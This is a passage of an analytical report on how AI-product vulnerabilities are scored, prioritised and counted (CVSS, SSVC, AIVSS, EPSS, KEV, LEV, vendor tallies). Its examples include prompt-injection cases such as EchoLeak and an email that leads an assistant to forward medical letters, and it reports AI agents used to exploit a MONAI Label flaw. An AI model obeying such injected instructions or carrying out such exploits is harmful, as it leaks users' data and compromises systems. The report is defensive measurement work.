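FIRST lists monetary losses among the factors outside the scope of CVSS, even when they result from an attacker exploiting the system. A scorer who wants to record a $50,000 bill has to describe it as a loss of availability, and the score would be the same for a bill of $50.

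In the environmental metrics of CVSS version 4.0, a customer can mark an attack on integrity or availability as a danger to human safety, which may raise the score. A hospital could do this for the altered medical advice. The jailbreak would still not fit, because it leaves the chatbot's data and service intact, and the possible victim is a stranger whom the user might poison.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, ran into these limits when they tried to score a whole application. They modelled a healthcare assistant that reads patients' records, calls outside tools and passes information to a language model. They drew trees of the steps an attacker could take towards three goals: interfering with treatment, leaking records and stopping the service. They took each step's exploitability from a comparable CVE, or adapted it by analogy where no CVE matched.

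To combine the steps of an attack, they used the easiest option where the attacker had a choice and the hardest step where the attacker needed all of them. They added the impact only once, at the final goal. Many of the scores were about 7.5 because the CVSS equations give confidentiality, integrity and availability the same weights. Any simple network attack that causes a high loss in one of the three scores 7.5, whether it leaks a record or changes a treatment.

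Nagaraja and Bahsi say that CVSS version 3.1 has no native way to represent endless loops of agents and tools calling each other, attacks that multiply costs, or leaks between customers who share a model. Scorers must fit these into the existing metrics, so different attacks end up with similar scores. They expect version 4.0 to do better but have not yet repeated the analysis with it.

They also admit that much of the clustering came from their own choices to assume no defences and give each goal a single high loss. Scores spread out once they added defences, and they recommend using the results to compare defences. They modelled the assistant only on paper, so the study shows what the formula can distinguish but not how often such attacks succeed.

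### Disagreement between scorers

People also rate ordinary flaws inconsistently. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Participants had particular trouble with attack vector and privileges required. Some of the difference between Microsoft's and the NVD's ratings of EchoLeak may therefore have nothing to do with AI.

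Jafarikhah and colleagues also asked six language models to rate more than 31,000 CVEs from their descriptions alone. GPT-5 did best overall, but on attack complexity it matched the published rating for 84.7% of the flaws. A program that always answered "low" would have matched 83.9%. The models tended to get the same flaws wrong, which the researchers attribute to descriptions that leave out necessary details.

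EchoLeak's description, for example, is a single sentence: an AI command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Readers can't tell from this whether the victim had to do anything or whether the attack worked every time. To check the score, they need the original research, which many records don't have.

Automatic scoring may also push scores up. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained a small model on flaws from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. The model's severity band matched the NVD's for 69.9% of them, but it rated 7,568 flaws critical, 58% more than the 4,800 in the NVD. The NVD rated fewer than half of those 7,568 critical.

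Dixit and colleagues point out that the NVD's ratings aren't definitive either, since its analysts disagree and revise their answers. Still, an analyst who used this model to fill gaps in a dataset would report far more critical flaws than one who used the NVD's scores. Inflated severity ratings in AI-written reports would also raise the total.

### Missing scores in the NVD

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to complete every NVD record and changed where severity scores come from. Until then, it had scored nearly every CVE itself, even if the vendor had already supplied a score. According to Dixit and colleagues, NIST now prioritises flaws that are listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, or that affect software the US government uses or software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical.

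NIST also moved its backlog of unprocessed records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely adds a score when the vendor or another CNA has provided one, and it re-examines an edited record only if it knows the change matters. Anyone can request a score by email, but NIST will respond only as its resources allow.

The pressure on NIST was still growing, since submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Putting exploited flaws first seems sensible if analysts can't examine everything, but a new AI agent framework that is popular with small companies and not used in government could easily fall outside the priorities.

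This affects a tally of critical AI flaws in two ways. First, the tally leaves out flaws without scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst finds 200 CVEs in AI products, of which 120 have scores and 18 are critical. The true number of critical flaws, by the same scorers' standards, could be anything from 18 to 98. If the other 80 resembled the first 120, the total would be 30. They probably don't, because NIST chose its priorities to pick out the flaws that matter most.

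The other effect is that the vendor's score is more often the only one. For EchoLeak, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) displays Microsoft's score of 9.3, or "critical", while Intruder displays the NVD's 7.5. If Microsoft published an identical flaw today with a score of 9.3, the NVD would normally not add its own. An analyst who prefers the NVD's score when there is one would count EchoLeak as high and the new flaw as critical, so the total of critical flaws would rise because NIST had changed its procedures.

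If a vendor tends to score its own flaws low, the error would be to understate severity instead. To see which is happening, a reader can check the full records for who supplied each score. An analyst can use scores from the same supplier throughout and state how many records had no score. Treating a missing score as "not critical" is the worst option, because AI would then look more secure whenever NIST's workload kept it from scoring records.

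### Environmental metrics

Because one score may not fit every deployment, FIRST recommends that customers adjust the base score for their own. A base score describes the reasonable worst case, so if an attack needs a particular configuration, the scorer assumes that the product has it. The email assistant that can make payments would therefore get the same base score even for customers who had switched payments off.

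With environmental metrics, a customer can replace any base rating with one that describes its own system. It can also multiply the weight for confidentiality, integrity or availability by 1.5 if that property matters a great deal to the organisation, or by 0.5 if it matters little. The equations are otherwise nearly the same as those for the base score.

A hospital whose Copilot could read patients' letters might set its need for confidentiality to high when scoring EchoLeak. That raises the weight for the data loss from 0.56 to 0.84 and the score from 9.3 to the maximum of 10. A company whose Copilot could read only public brochures might change the loss of confidentiality to none, which lowers the score to 5.8. Both adjusted scores exclude the temporal metrics.

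This is an improvement, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends it. It can't do much for a public count, because each customer gets a different result and the NVD has none of them. It also leaves out the number of users and the chance that an attempt will work. FIRST fitted both versions of CVSS to expert judgement, which is evidence that the scores reflect what specialists consider severe, but little evidence about whether flaws with higher scores do more damage.

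### SSVC decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the numeric score with a recommended action. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, developed it, and CISA uses its own version. An analyst answers a few questions in order, and the answers determine the action. In CISA's version, the analyst considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. The results range from "track", which means monitoring the flaw, to "act", which means fixing it as soon as possible.

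CISA recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak, judged that the attack could be automated, and rated its technical impact "total". It leaves the question about importance to each organisation, so the hospital and the brochure company could reach different decisions from the same record. Someone can dispute one of the answers without arguing over the decimal places of a score.

Those answers still depend on judgement. CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial", according to OpenCVE's history. SSVC also has no question about how often an attack works, although an analyst could consider this when deciding whether attackers can automate it. A low success rate matters much less if an attacker's software can send 1,000 emails.

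CERT/CC has also rewritten CVSS version 4.0 as decision tables that give a severity band instead of a numerical score. In guidance for a pilot project, the CVE Program suggests using language models to attempt an SSVC analysis where practical, and recording the deployment conditions an attack depends on. Using language models could fill many gaps quickly, but the weak results on attack complexity are a reason to check their answers. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether SSVC leads organisations to fix the most harmful AI flaws first.

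### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has designed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. According to Spektion (2026), a security vendor, AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it based on ten "amplification factors", including how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. OWASP calls this a "force multiplier", because the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can do more. Like CVSS scores, AIVSS scores range from 0 to 10.

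Unlike the base score, this would give a higher score to a version of the invented email assistant that sends replies without asking than to one that waits for the user's approval. But the scale stops at 10, so a flaw that starts at 9.3 can rise by only 0.7, however powerful the agent is. The most dangerous agents may therefore score close to moderately dangerous ones.

Any dispute about the base score also affects the AIVSS score. According to Spektion, AIVSS needs a published CVE, so it would not help with a jailbreak to which a CNA had declined to assign one. Version 0.8 appeared on 19 March 2026, and validation of its weights was still under way, according to the summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. Until somebody compares the scores with real attacks, or at least with independent expert rankings, an AIVSS score is a structured opinion about an agent, though it may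 well help a company decide which of its own agents to restrict.

### Why the scores should not be added or averaged

Adding up CVSS scores doesn't produce a meaningful total, because the scores only rank flaws by severity. Experts judged that some combinations of metric values were more severe than others, and FIRST spread the results over a scale with 101 possible values. A flaw with a score of 8 is therefore not necessarily twice as bad as one with a score of 4, and the step from 3 to 4 is not necessarily equal to the step from 8 to 9.

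Adding CVSS scores gives absurd results. Three minor flaws that score 3.5 each add up to 10.5, which is more than EchoLeak's score. Splitting one of those flaws into two records would make the product look even worse.

Averages have the opposite problem. A product whose only known flaw scores 9.3 has an average of 9.3. If researchers then find four more flaws that each score 4.0, the average falls to about 5.1. The lower average makes the product look safer, even though it now has five known flaws instead of one.

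Even a perfect severity scale would leave out most of what determines exposure. The invented email assistant's exposure rose 25-fold when it gained the power to make payments. Multiplying a base score by the number of users would miss that increase, because the score doesn't include how often attacks occur, how often they succeed or how much each victim loses. Vendors don't seem to treat the score as a measure of the value at stake either, since Anthropic paid $100 for the coding-agent flaw it had rated 9.4.

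Analysts who need a summary can report the number of flaws in each severity band, the CVSS version, the source of the scores and the number of records without a score. For a small set of AI flaws, publishing the full ratings is better. Readers could then see that EchoLeak and an attack that changed a patient's treatment each received a 7.5 from at least one scorer, even though the first leaked data and the second could have injured someone.

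## Predicting and recording exploitation with EPSS and KEV

Analysts narrow down a long list of vulnerabilities by using EPSS scores to identify those that attackers are likely to exploit and CISA's KEV catalogue to identify those they have already exploited. Both depend on somebody noticing the attacks.

### How EPSS produces a score

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes a cycle of five steps. The EPSS team collects information about vulnerabilities, collects daily evidence of exploitation, trains a model to relate the two, and measures the model's performance. The model then gives every published CVE a new score each day.

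By June 2026, EPSS had scored more than 318,000 CVEs. It scores a CVE only if the CVE's record is public. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security found at least 1,983 CVE identifiers in public use that had no record.

In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) described version 3 of EPSS. They started with 28,724 possible inputs, dropped the rare ones and kept 1,477.

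| Type of input | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Whether Microsoft makes the product |
| Type of weakness | 188 | Whether the flaw is an SQL injection |
| Words in the description | 147 | "Remote attacker" |
| References | 17 | How many links the record has |
| CVSS ratings | 15 | Whether the attacker needs an account |
| Security testing tools | 4 | Whether a particular tool can scan for the flaw |
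| Published exploit code | 3 | Whether there is code on GitHub |
| Public lists | 3 | Whether the flaw is in KEV |
| Social media | 3 | Mentions on Twitter in the past week |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

EPSS version 3 had no separate input for vendors with fewer than ten CVEs, so it had to score a young AI company's first vulnerabilities from the model's other inputs.

The model learns to predict whether sensors will detect an attack. For version 3, the sensor data came from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation. Some sensors compare network traffic with signatures, or patterns of known attacks. Others are honeypots, decoy computers set up to be attacked. For each CVE and each day, the training data contain a 1 if any of these partners reported an attempt to exploit it and a 0 if none did. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target never had the flaw.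 Between July 2016 and December 2022, the partners detected attempts against 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of those published.

Version 1 of EPSS forecast exploitation within 12 months. Users found this impractical because they plan patching for the next few weeks, so later versions forecast exploitation within 30 days. Since version 2, the model has been a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts flaws by features such as whether exploit code is public and whether the attacker needs an account, and corrects some of the error left by earlier trees.

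Recent attacks on a flaw do not raise its daily EPSS score, because the model uses attack data only in training. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. Some partners sell their attack data, and daily scores that reflected it would reveal it. A model that used recent attacks as an input would give very low scores to every flaw that had none. FIRST therefore tells users who have evidence of exploitation to trust it over the score.

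### How well it predicts

FIRST compares two rules for choosing which flaws to fix, using 139,473 CVEs that had CVSS scores on 1 October 2023. Sensors detected attacks on 3,852 of them over the next 30 days. The comparison uses two measures: efficiency, the share of chosen flaws that attackers then tried to exploit, and coverage, the share of attacked flaws that the rule had chosen.

| Rule | Flaws chosen | Of these, attacked | Efficiency | Coverage |
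|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65.2% | 63.2% |

The EPSS rule required less than a twentieth of the work but missed 1,417 attacked flaws. It is the better rule for a company that can fix only a few thousand flaws. However, the model was trained and tested on the same kind of sensor data, so this test can't reveal attacks that the sensors don't detect.

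Empirical Security released the current version of EPSS, version 5, on 15 June 2026. It is better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are closer to the observed frequencies, and better at recognising published exploit code. On data from 4 May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.025. Jacobs and colleagues reported 0.779 for version 3, but they used different test data, so the lower scores don't mean the model has become worse. Version 4 also broadened what counts as exploitation to include malware activity and detections on individual computers, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*.

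FIRST does not publish the data, model or code behind EPSS, partly because commercial partners asked it not to share their data. Outsiders can check the scores against attacks they have seen, but they can't inspect the model to see how it treats AI flaws.

### What happens to a behavioural weakness

The first version of EPSS needed only 16 facts about a flaw and ran in a spreadsheet, so anyone could have used it to score a flaw without a CVE identifier, such as the invoice trick. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that version 2 gave this up for a more accurate model that FIRST's team runs centrally.

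Suppose a CNA does assign an identifier, and criminals then send the invoice to thousands of people. The training data will show a 1 only if a partner's sensor detects the email, classifies it as an attack and matches it to the right CVE.

There is good evidence that sensors miss attacks on ordinary software. Jacobs and colleagues state that a signature-based sensor can't detect an attack for which nobody has written a signature. CERT/CC (2022) estimated that only about 10% of CVEs had one. That estimate dates from version 2 of EPSS, and newer kinds of detection have probably increased coverage since then, but nobody outside the project can easily check by how much.

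Even a recognised attack may not count towards any CVE. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) noted that common web flaws such as cross-site scripting rarely get individual signatures, because one general signature catches the whole class. A sensor can then detect a cross-site scripting attempt without identifying which flaw it targeted.

Applying these limits to prompt injection is an inference, though a fairly safe one. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways, so a fixed pattern would miss many of them. A filter that caught hidden instructions would probably work like a general signature, and would not identify which of fifty email assistants the attacker was targeting. If the assistant runs on its vendor's servers, a sensor in the customer's office might record only an ordinary email arriving. Detection on individual computers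 could help when an agent is tricked into running malware on a laptop, but not when it is tricked into forwarding an email.

In all these cases, the training data show a 0, just as they would if nobody had attacked. FIRST warns that "absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". Keeping recent attacks out of the daily inputs stops the model from lowering a flaw's score just because sensors detected nothing last week. But the zeros remain in the training data, and the model could learn from them that flaws resembling prompt injection are rarely exploited.

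EPSS could also score some records too high. Since version 4, it has sorted types of weakness into 22 categories. If prompt injection shares a category with older injection flaws, which attackers use often, prompt injection CVEs may score higher than their own history of exploitation justifies. A direct test would compare the scores of AI-related CVEs with attacks that AI vendors have logged on their own systems.

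### Adding up the probabilities

Unlike CVSS scores, EPSS scores are probabilities, so analysts can combine them. Suppose a company's AI products have 100 CVEs, each with a score of 1%. The expected number that sensors will see exploited in the next 30 days is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63%.

The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that the flaws are independent. If attackers used a tool that tried either all 100 flaws or none of them, the expected number would still be 1, but the chance of at least one would be only 1%. Flaws in the same product probably fall between independence and this all-or-nothing case. Both figures cover attempts anywhere the partners have sensors, so neither is the chance that somebody will attack this particular company.

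Suppose the products also have 50 behavioural weaknesses without identifiers, and attackers have a 4% chance of exploiting each one in the same period. The expected number of exploited weaknesses is then 3, and the chance of at least one being exploited is about 95%. The EPSS figures stay at 1 and 63% because they leave out weaknesses without identifiers.

### What gets into the KEV catalogue

Besides the CVE identifier and available remedy described earlier, KEV requires reliable evidence of exploitation. That evidence can include failed attempts, according to SC Media's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations*, and CISA buys some of it from threat intelligence services that run honeypots. The evidence isn't always public. SecurityWeek found no public reports of attacks for some entries, although CISA confirmed that attackers had used every flaw in the catalogue.

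CISA's definition of exploitation fits prompt injection poorly. Risk Based Prioritization's *CISA KEV* quotes CISA as requiring evidence that "execution of malicious code was performed". An email that causes an assistant to forward medical letters contains no code in the usual sense. A prompt injection with an identifier might still qualify for KEV, because CISA could interpret its definition broadly and it accepts workarounds as remedies.

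CISA has added flaws in several AI products to KEV, nearly all of them in 2026. The table combines a list that the security company Expel compiled up to 19 August with later reports, so it may be incomplete.

| Product | What it does | Entries | When added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Builds AI workflows from visual blocks | 6 | May 2025 to August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Connects software to many language models | At least 3 | May to September 2026 |
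| Ray | Spreads machine learning work over many computers | 1 | August 2026 |
| MLflow | Keeps track of machine learning experiments | 1 | August 2026 |
| MONAI Label | Helps label medical images | 1 | November 2026 |
| Trivy | Scans software for security flaws | 1 | March 2026 |
| Kestra | Automates workflows | At least 1 | September 2026 |
| Starlette | Helps programmers build web services | At least 1 | September 2026 |

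The September entries come from eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The last three products are general software that AI developers also use, and excluding them lowers the total from at least 15 to at least 12. According to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), CISA added 324 flaws of all kinds between January and 27 November 2026. At least 14 of those, or about 4%, are in AI products and related tools.

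The known flaws in the table are familiar software bugs, such as missing authentication and SQL injection. The MONAI Label flaw is a path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI agents used it to take full control of a machine. Although the attackers' tools were new, CVE and KEV were designed to record this kind of flaw.

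A flaw's absence from the KEV catalogue is weak evidence that it is safe. Jacobs and colleagues found that in December 2022 KEV contained only 5.9% of the nearly 8,000 CVEs that EPSS partners saw attackers try to exploit. Part of that gap comes from KEV's narrower remit, and part from EPSS counting attempts against targets that didn't have the flaw. An entry does set a deadline for government agencies. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that they had three days to deal with four flaws added on 20 November, compared with the usual two weeks under the older directive.

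### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

In 2025, Mell and Spring proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which uses a CVE's old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that sensors have already seen somebody exploit it:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the EPSS score at the start of a 30-day period, beginning with the CVE's first score. If the last period is shorter than 30 days, its score shrinks in proportion. The result is a minimum because EPSS does not factor in known attacks on a flaw, even though attackers who have used a flaw once are likely to use it again.

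Small probabilities add up over time. One flaw in a WordPress plugin had an EPSS score of around 5% in most of the 20 periods that Mell and Spring used, and never above 16%, but its LEV probability was 70%.

LEV can also show roughly how much a catalogue is missing. Mell and Spring found several hundred CVEs with probabilities close to 100%, many of which were not in the KEV lists they tested. Some of the missing CVEs may be outside a catalogue's scope, and for others the sensors may have recorded harmless scanning. Across 66,125 CVEs published since March 2023, the probabilities added up to 1,006 exploited flaws, or 1.5%. For CVEs of all ages the figure was 14.6%, although the older scores are less reliable.

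LEV is less useful for identifying which individual flaws have been exploited. Even a list of every CVE with an LEV probability above 10% included no more than 60% of the KEV catalogue. So many flaws have low probabilities that attackers inevitably use some of them, and LEV can't be used to identify which ones. Mell and Spring suggest giving a flaw a probability of 100% if it is in KEV, and otherwise using the higher of its EPSS score and LEV probability. They also say LEV's margin of error is unknown, because measuring it would require exploitation data that companies don't publish.

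LEV combines past EPSS scores, so it has the same problems with behavioural weaknesses. A weakness without an identifier has no scores to combine. Suppose the invoice trick had an identifier, but EPSS gave it 0.1% in each of 24 periods because sensors didn't recognise the attack. LEV would be about 2.4%. If the true chance of exploitation was 5% in each period, the probability that someone had already used the trick would be about 71%.

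### Expel's figure of 4.2%

In 2026, Expel reported that it was tracking more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors and had found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. It presents the result as a reason to concentrate on the few flaws worth fixing. That advice is sensible, but Expel sells security monitoring and could benefit if companies pay for help identifying those flaws.

Expel flagged 33 CVEs, which is 2.6% of 1,250, but all 33 were in ten tools that it examined closely. Those tools had 770 CVEs in total, so the share there is 4.3%. The published figure therefore seems to describe only the ten tools, not all 50 vendors. The 33 also can't be all the exploited flaws, because Expel's list of KEV entries includes flaws in Ray and MLflow, which are not among the ten tools.

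The total of 33 may reflect a cutoff of three flaws per tool. Expel gives exactly three flaws with exploitation evidence for nine of the ten tools, and six for Langflow, and it calls them the "top three". If it had stopped at five for those nine tools and found evidence for that many, the share would have been 6.6%.

Expel also defines evidence broadly, including high EPSS scores, which are predictions, and published code that demonstrates an attack. For one flaw in Gradio, a tool for building web pages around AI models, Expel cites demonstration code and an EPSS score of 85% but no attack. Counting only KEV entries gives 11 flaws, or about 0.9% of 1,250, compared with about 0.5% for all CVEs in December 2024. The AI flaws that Expel tracks may therefore have been exploited at least as often as other flaws. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and Expel chose which products to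 track.

Expel's analysis offers only a limited check on EPSS. It gives scores for nine of the 11 KEV flaws, ranging from 17% to 100%, so a 10% threshold would have flagged all nine. But Expel published those scores after CISA had listed the flaws, and version 3 of EPSS used KEV listings as an input. Testing the forecasts would require scores from before the first attacks, and scores for AI flaws that nobody attacked.

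A low exploitation rate could mean that attackers ignore most recorded AI flaws. That would be normal, since Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that sensors have detected exploitation of only about 6% of all published CVEs. AI products also tend to be new, and Mell and Spring's estimates were much lower for recent flaws than for CVEs of all ages.

The rate could also be low because people miss most attacks. This seems less likely for the kinds of flaw that dominate Expel's list. Many of them let an attacker run code on a server that may be open to the internet, where sensors work best. If criminals were using hundreds of similar flaws on a large scale, EPSS partners would probably have noticed many of them.

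Missed attacks are a much more serious possibility for prompt injection. Expel does not classify any of the 33 flaws as prompt injection, although it warns that attackers could use prompt injection to reach some of them. The list would look the same whether attackers prefer ordinary bugs, which work more reliably, or use prompt injection every day without any sensor recognising it. Vendors of AI assistants could help settle this by publishing how often they find hidden instructions in real emails and documents, and how often their products follow them. Without such data, the 4.2% is a rough figure for software flaws in ten AI tools, and an analyst shouldn't apply it to the behaviour of the models those tools run.

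## Choosing which records count as AI vulnerabilities

Expel's 4.2% is a share of the CVEs that Expel regards as AI-related. Anyone who publishes a total has to decide which records to count, and companies disagree about this. For 2024, the highest of three published totals is nearly 400 times the lowest.

### Published totals for 2024 and 2025

Jordan (2025) counted four AI vulnerabilities for 2024 in *State of AI Vulnerability 2025*, written for Fluency Security, which sells security-monitoring software. Wallarm's *API ThreatStats Report 2026* (2026) gives 439 for the same year. Wallarm sells protection for application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to call one another. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 1,583 in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, written for TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro.

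| Source | 2024 | 2025 | What gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (Fluency) | 4 | 13 by about mid-year | CVEs in AI frameworks and their implementations, "not just secondary tooling" |
| Wallarm | 439 | 2,185 | "AI-related" flaws, with a change of definition between the years |
| Girnus and colleagues (TrendAI) | 1,583 | 2,130 | CVEs that pass a keyword search and a language model's check, including flaws in graphics hardware |

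Jordan published the identifiers, so readers can check the list against the rule. The 13 rows for 2025 contain 14 identifiers. Two are for a WordPress plugin, which Jordan describes as an edge case, and one is for ASUS AI Suite 3, a program for adjusting fans and processor speeds on a motherboard. Excluding these three would leave 11. Only three of the 14 involve prompt injection.

Jordan's rule for inclusion also seems to have loosened between 2024 and 2025. All four entries for 2024 are prompt injections, while the 2025 list adds ordinary bugs such as unsafe file loading in BentoML, a tool for running models. Expel lists a bug of the same type, CVE-2024-11392 in Hugging Face's Transformers library, but Jordan's 2024 list omits it. Some of the rise from four to 13 therefore comes from what Jordan chose to include.

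Girnus and colleagues found 6,086 AI vulnerabilities for 2018 to 2025, but more than half of them (3,127) concern graphics processors and related software, such as NVIDIA's drivers. Companies that train models need to patch those drivers, as do people who play video games. Without this category, the total is 2,959.

Excluding hardware flaws would also change the trend. Girnus and colleagues' growth rates and forecasts imply about 750 hardware flaws in 2024 and 910 in 2025. Without these, the yearly total rises from roughly 835 to 1,220, an increase of 46% rather than the published 34.6%. The narrower definition gives a smaller total but faster growth, so an analyst could use either definition to alarm people.

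Wallarm's rise of 398% is harder to interpret. Wallarm originally linked 99% of the 439 flaws it counted for 2024 to APIs, according to Security Magazine's *Report finds 1,025% rise in AI vulnerabilities, many tied to APIs* (2025). Wallarm's 2026 report lowers that share to 77%, but then calculates growth as if all 439 had involved APIs. The share for 2025 was 36%, which leaves 1,399 AI flaws unconnected to APIs that year, compared with about five in 2024 using the original share or 100 using the revised one.

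Such a jump looks more like a change in what Wallarm collected than a change in AI software, especially since Girnus and colleagues found well over 1,000 AI flaws in 2024. Wallarm acknowledges that "definitions tightened", which would normally lower the later count. But it drew the 2025 figure from 67,058 "security bulletins", while Girnus and colleagues had only 48,164 CVEs of all kinds for that year. Wallarm's *AI Is the New Risk Multiplier* (2026), the web page advertising the report, gives the 398% figure without mentioning definitions.

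The two large totals for 2025 differ by less than 3%, but they don't confirm each other, because the counts within them disagree. Wallarm attributes 315 flaws to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, while Girnus and colleagues attribute 95 to MCP servers. Wallarm's quarterly reports don't fit its annual total very well either. It reported 34 flaws tied to AI-related APIs for the second quarter of 2025, a rate of 136 a year, but its annual figure for flaws involving both AI and APIs is 786.

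Such numbers lose their definitions as other people repeat them. *The AI Factor*, from another security vendor, Black Kite, credits Trend Micro but introduces Trend Micro's total as what "the industry recorded". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Surge Drives Record 1205% Increase in API Vulnerabilities* gives Wallarm's earlier rise of 1,025% as 1,205%. Going from 39 flaws to 439 is a rise of 1,025%, and no whole starting number would make the rise to 439 equal 1,205%, so somebody probably transposed two digits.

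### How each method errs

A keyword search selects records that contain words such as "AI" or "prompt". It takes little work, and anyone can repeat it if the analyst publishes the words. But it can include records about products like AI Suite 3 just because of their names, and it misses records that describe a flaw in an AI product without using any of the words.

Abbreviations can also cause records to be misclassified. Girnus and colleagues classified 102 CVEs as affecting MCP servers, of which 95 date from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven would have to date from 2023 or earlier, but Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024. Unless the figures mix different periods, those seven are mistakes, perhaps because MCP also stands for other things.

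Analysts can avoid the problem of wording by listing products and counting every CVE in them. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) used this approach and found 529 CVEs in software for building and running language models, with 226 in the model layer, 38 in the data layer and the rest elsewhere.

The count depends on which products the list's compilers include. Expel's list includes n8n, a general tool for automating office tasks that can also run AI agents. n8n has 161 CVEs, more than any of the other nine products that Expel examined closely. Expel also counts a flaw in the Trivy security scanner under LiteLLM. The choice of products can even reverse a trend. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) counted flaws in the packages that language-model projects depend on, and found that the number peaked in 2021 and then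 declined, but Girnus and colleagues' total nearly quadrupled between 2021 and 2025.

Product lists also include flaws that have nothing to do with AI. For example, one CVE in Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, describes a flaw that let users with read-only access to a channel pin messages in it. However, any list that left out GitLab would miss a prompt injection flaw there.

Searching by weakness class, such as CWE-1427 for prompt injection, seems more precise but misses the many records that have no useful class. Only 664 of Girnus and colleagues' 6,086 AI vulnerabilities had one, so a search by class would have missed at least 89% of them. Searching by broader groups can include vulnerabilities that aren't specific to AI. For example, CWE's collection of weaknesses related to AI products includes path traversal, which is common in all kinds of software.

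Combining methods doesn't guarantee a sensible result. Wallarm used keywords, products, weakness classes and CVSS ratings to sort the 245 flaws that CISA added to its KEV catalogue in 2025, and labelled 58 of them (24%) AI-related. CISA added nearly all the known KEV entries for AI products in 2026, so 58 is surprisingly high for 2025. AI flaws made up only about 3% of the bulletins that Wallarm examined. On those figures, either attackers were about nine times as likely to exploit an AI flaw as any other flaw, or Wallarm applied a looser rule to KEV than to the bulletins. Wallarm doesn't name the 58 flaws, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

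Even a database built for AI can give a misleading count. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts submissions from contributors and doesn't depend on CVE identifiers. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it lists 13 vulnerabilities for 2022 and 27 for 2023. Contributors have added incident reports since then, but AVID lists no vulnerabilities for 2024.

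### False alarms in a rare category

Language models can classify records using the whole description, so they can often distinguish a motherboard utility from an AI assistant. They still make mistakes, and when few records are relevant, even a low error rate can make the total very inaccurate.

Suppose an analyst uses a classifier to search 100,000 CVE records, of which 500 concern AI. The classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the AI records, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it rejects 99% of the others.

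| | Concern AI | Don't concern AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 995 | 1,470 |
| Rejected | 25 | 98,505 | 98,530 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The analyst would report 1,470 AI vulnerabilities, almost three times the true number, and two in three of those records would be misclassified. The classifier would still be 99% accurate across all records.

An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total. The false-alarm rate here is 1%, so:

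relevant share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

= (0.0147 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.005, or 500 records

In practice, this correction is very sensitive to errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the analyst tested the classifier on 1,000 irrelevant records and it flagged ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected total could be anywhere from zero to about 1,000.

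Checking a sample of flagged records by hand works better. If the analyst reads 200 of the 1,470 and finds that 65 concern AI, the number of correct flags is probably between 380 and 570. The analyst still can't tell from this sample how many relevant records the classifier rejected. With only 25 relevant records among the 98,530 rejected, a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

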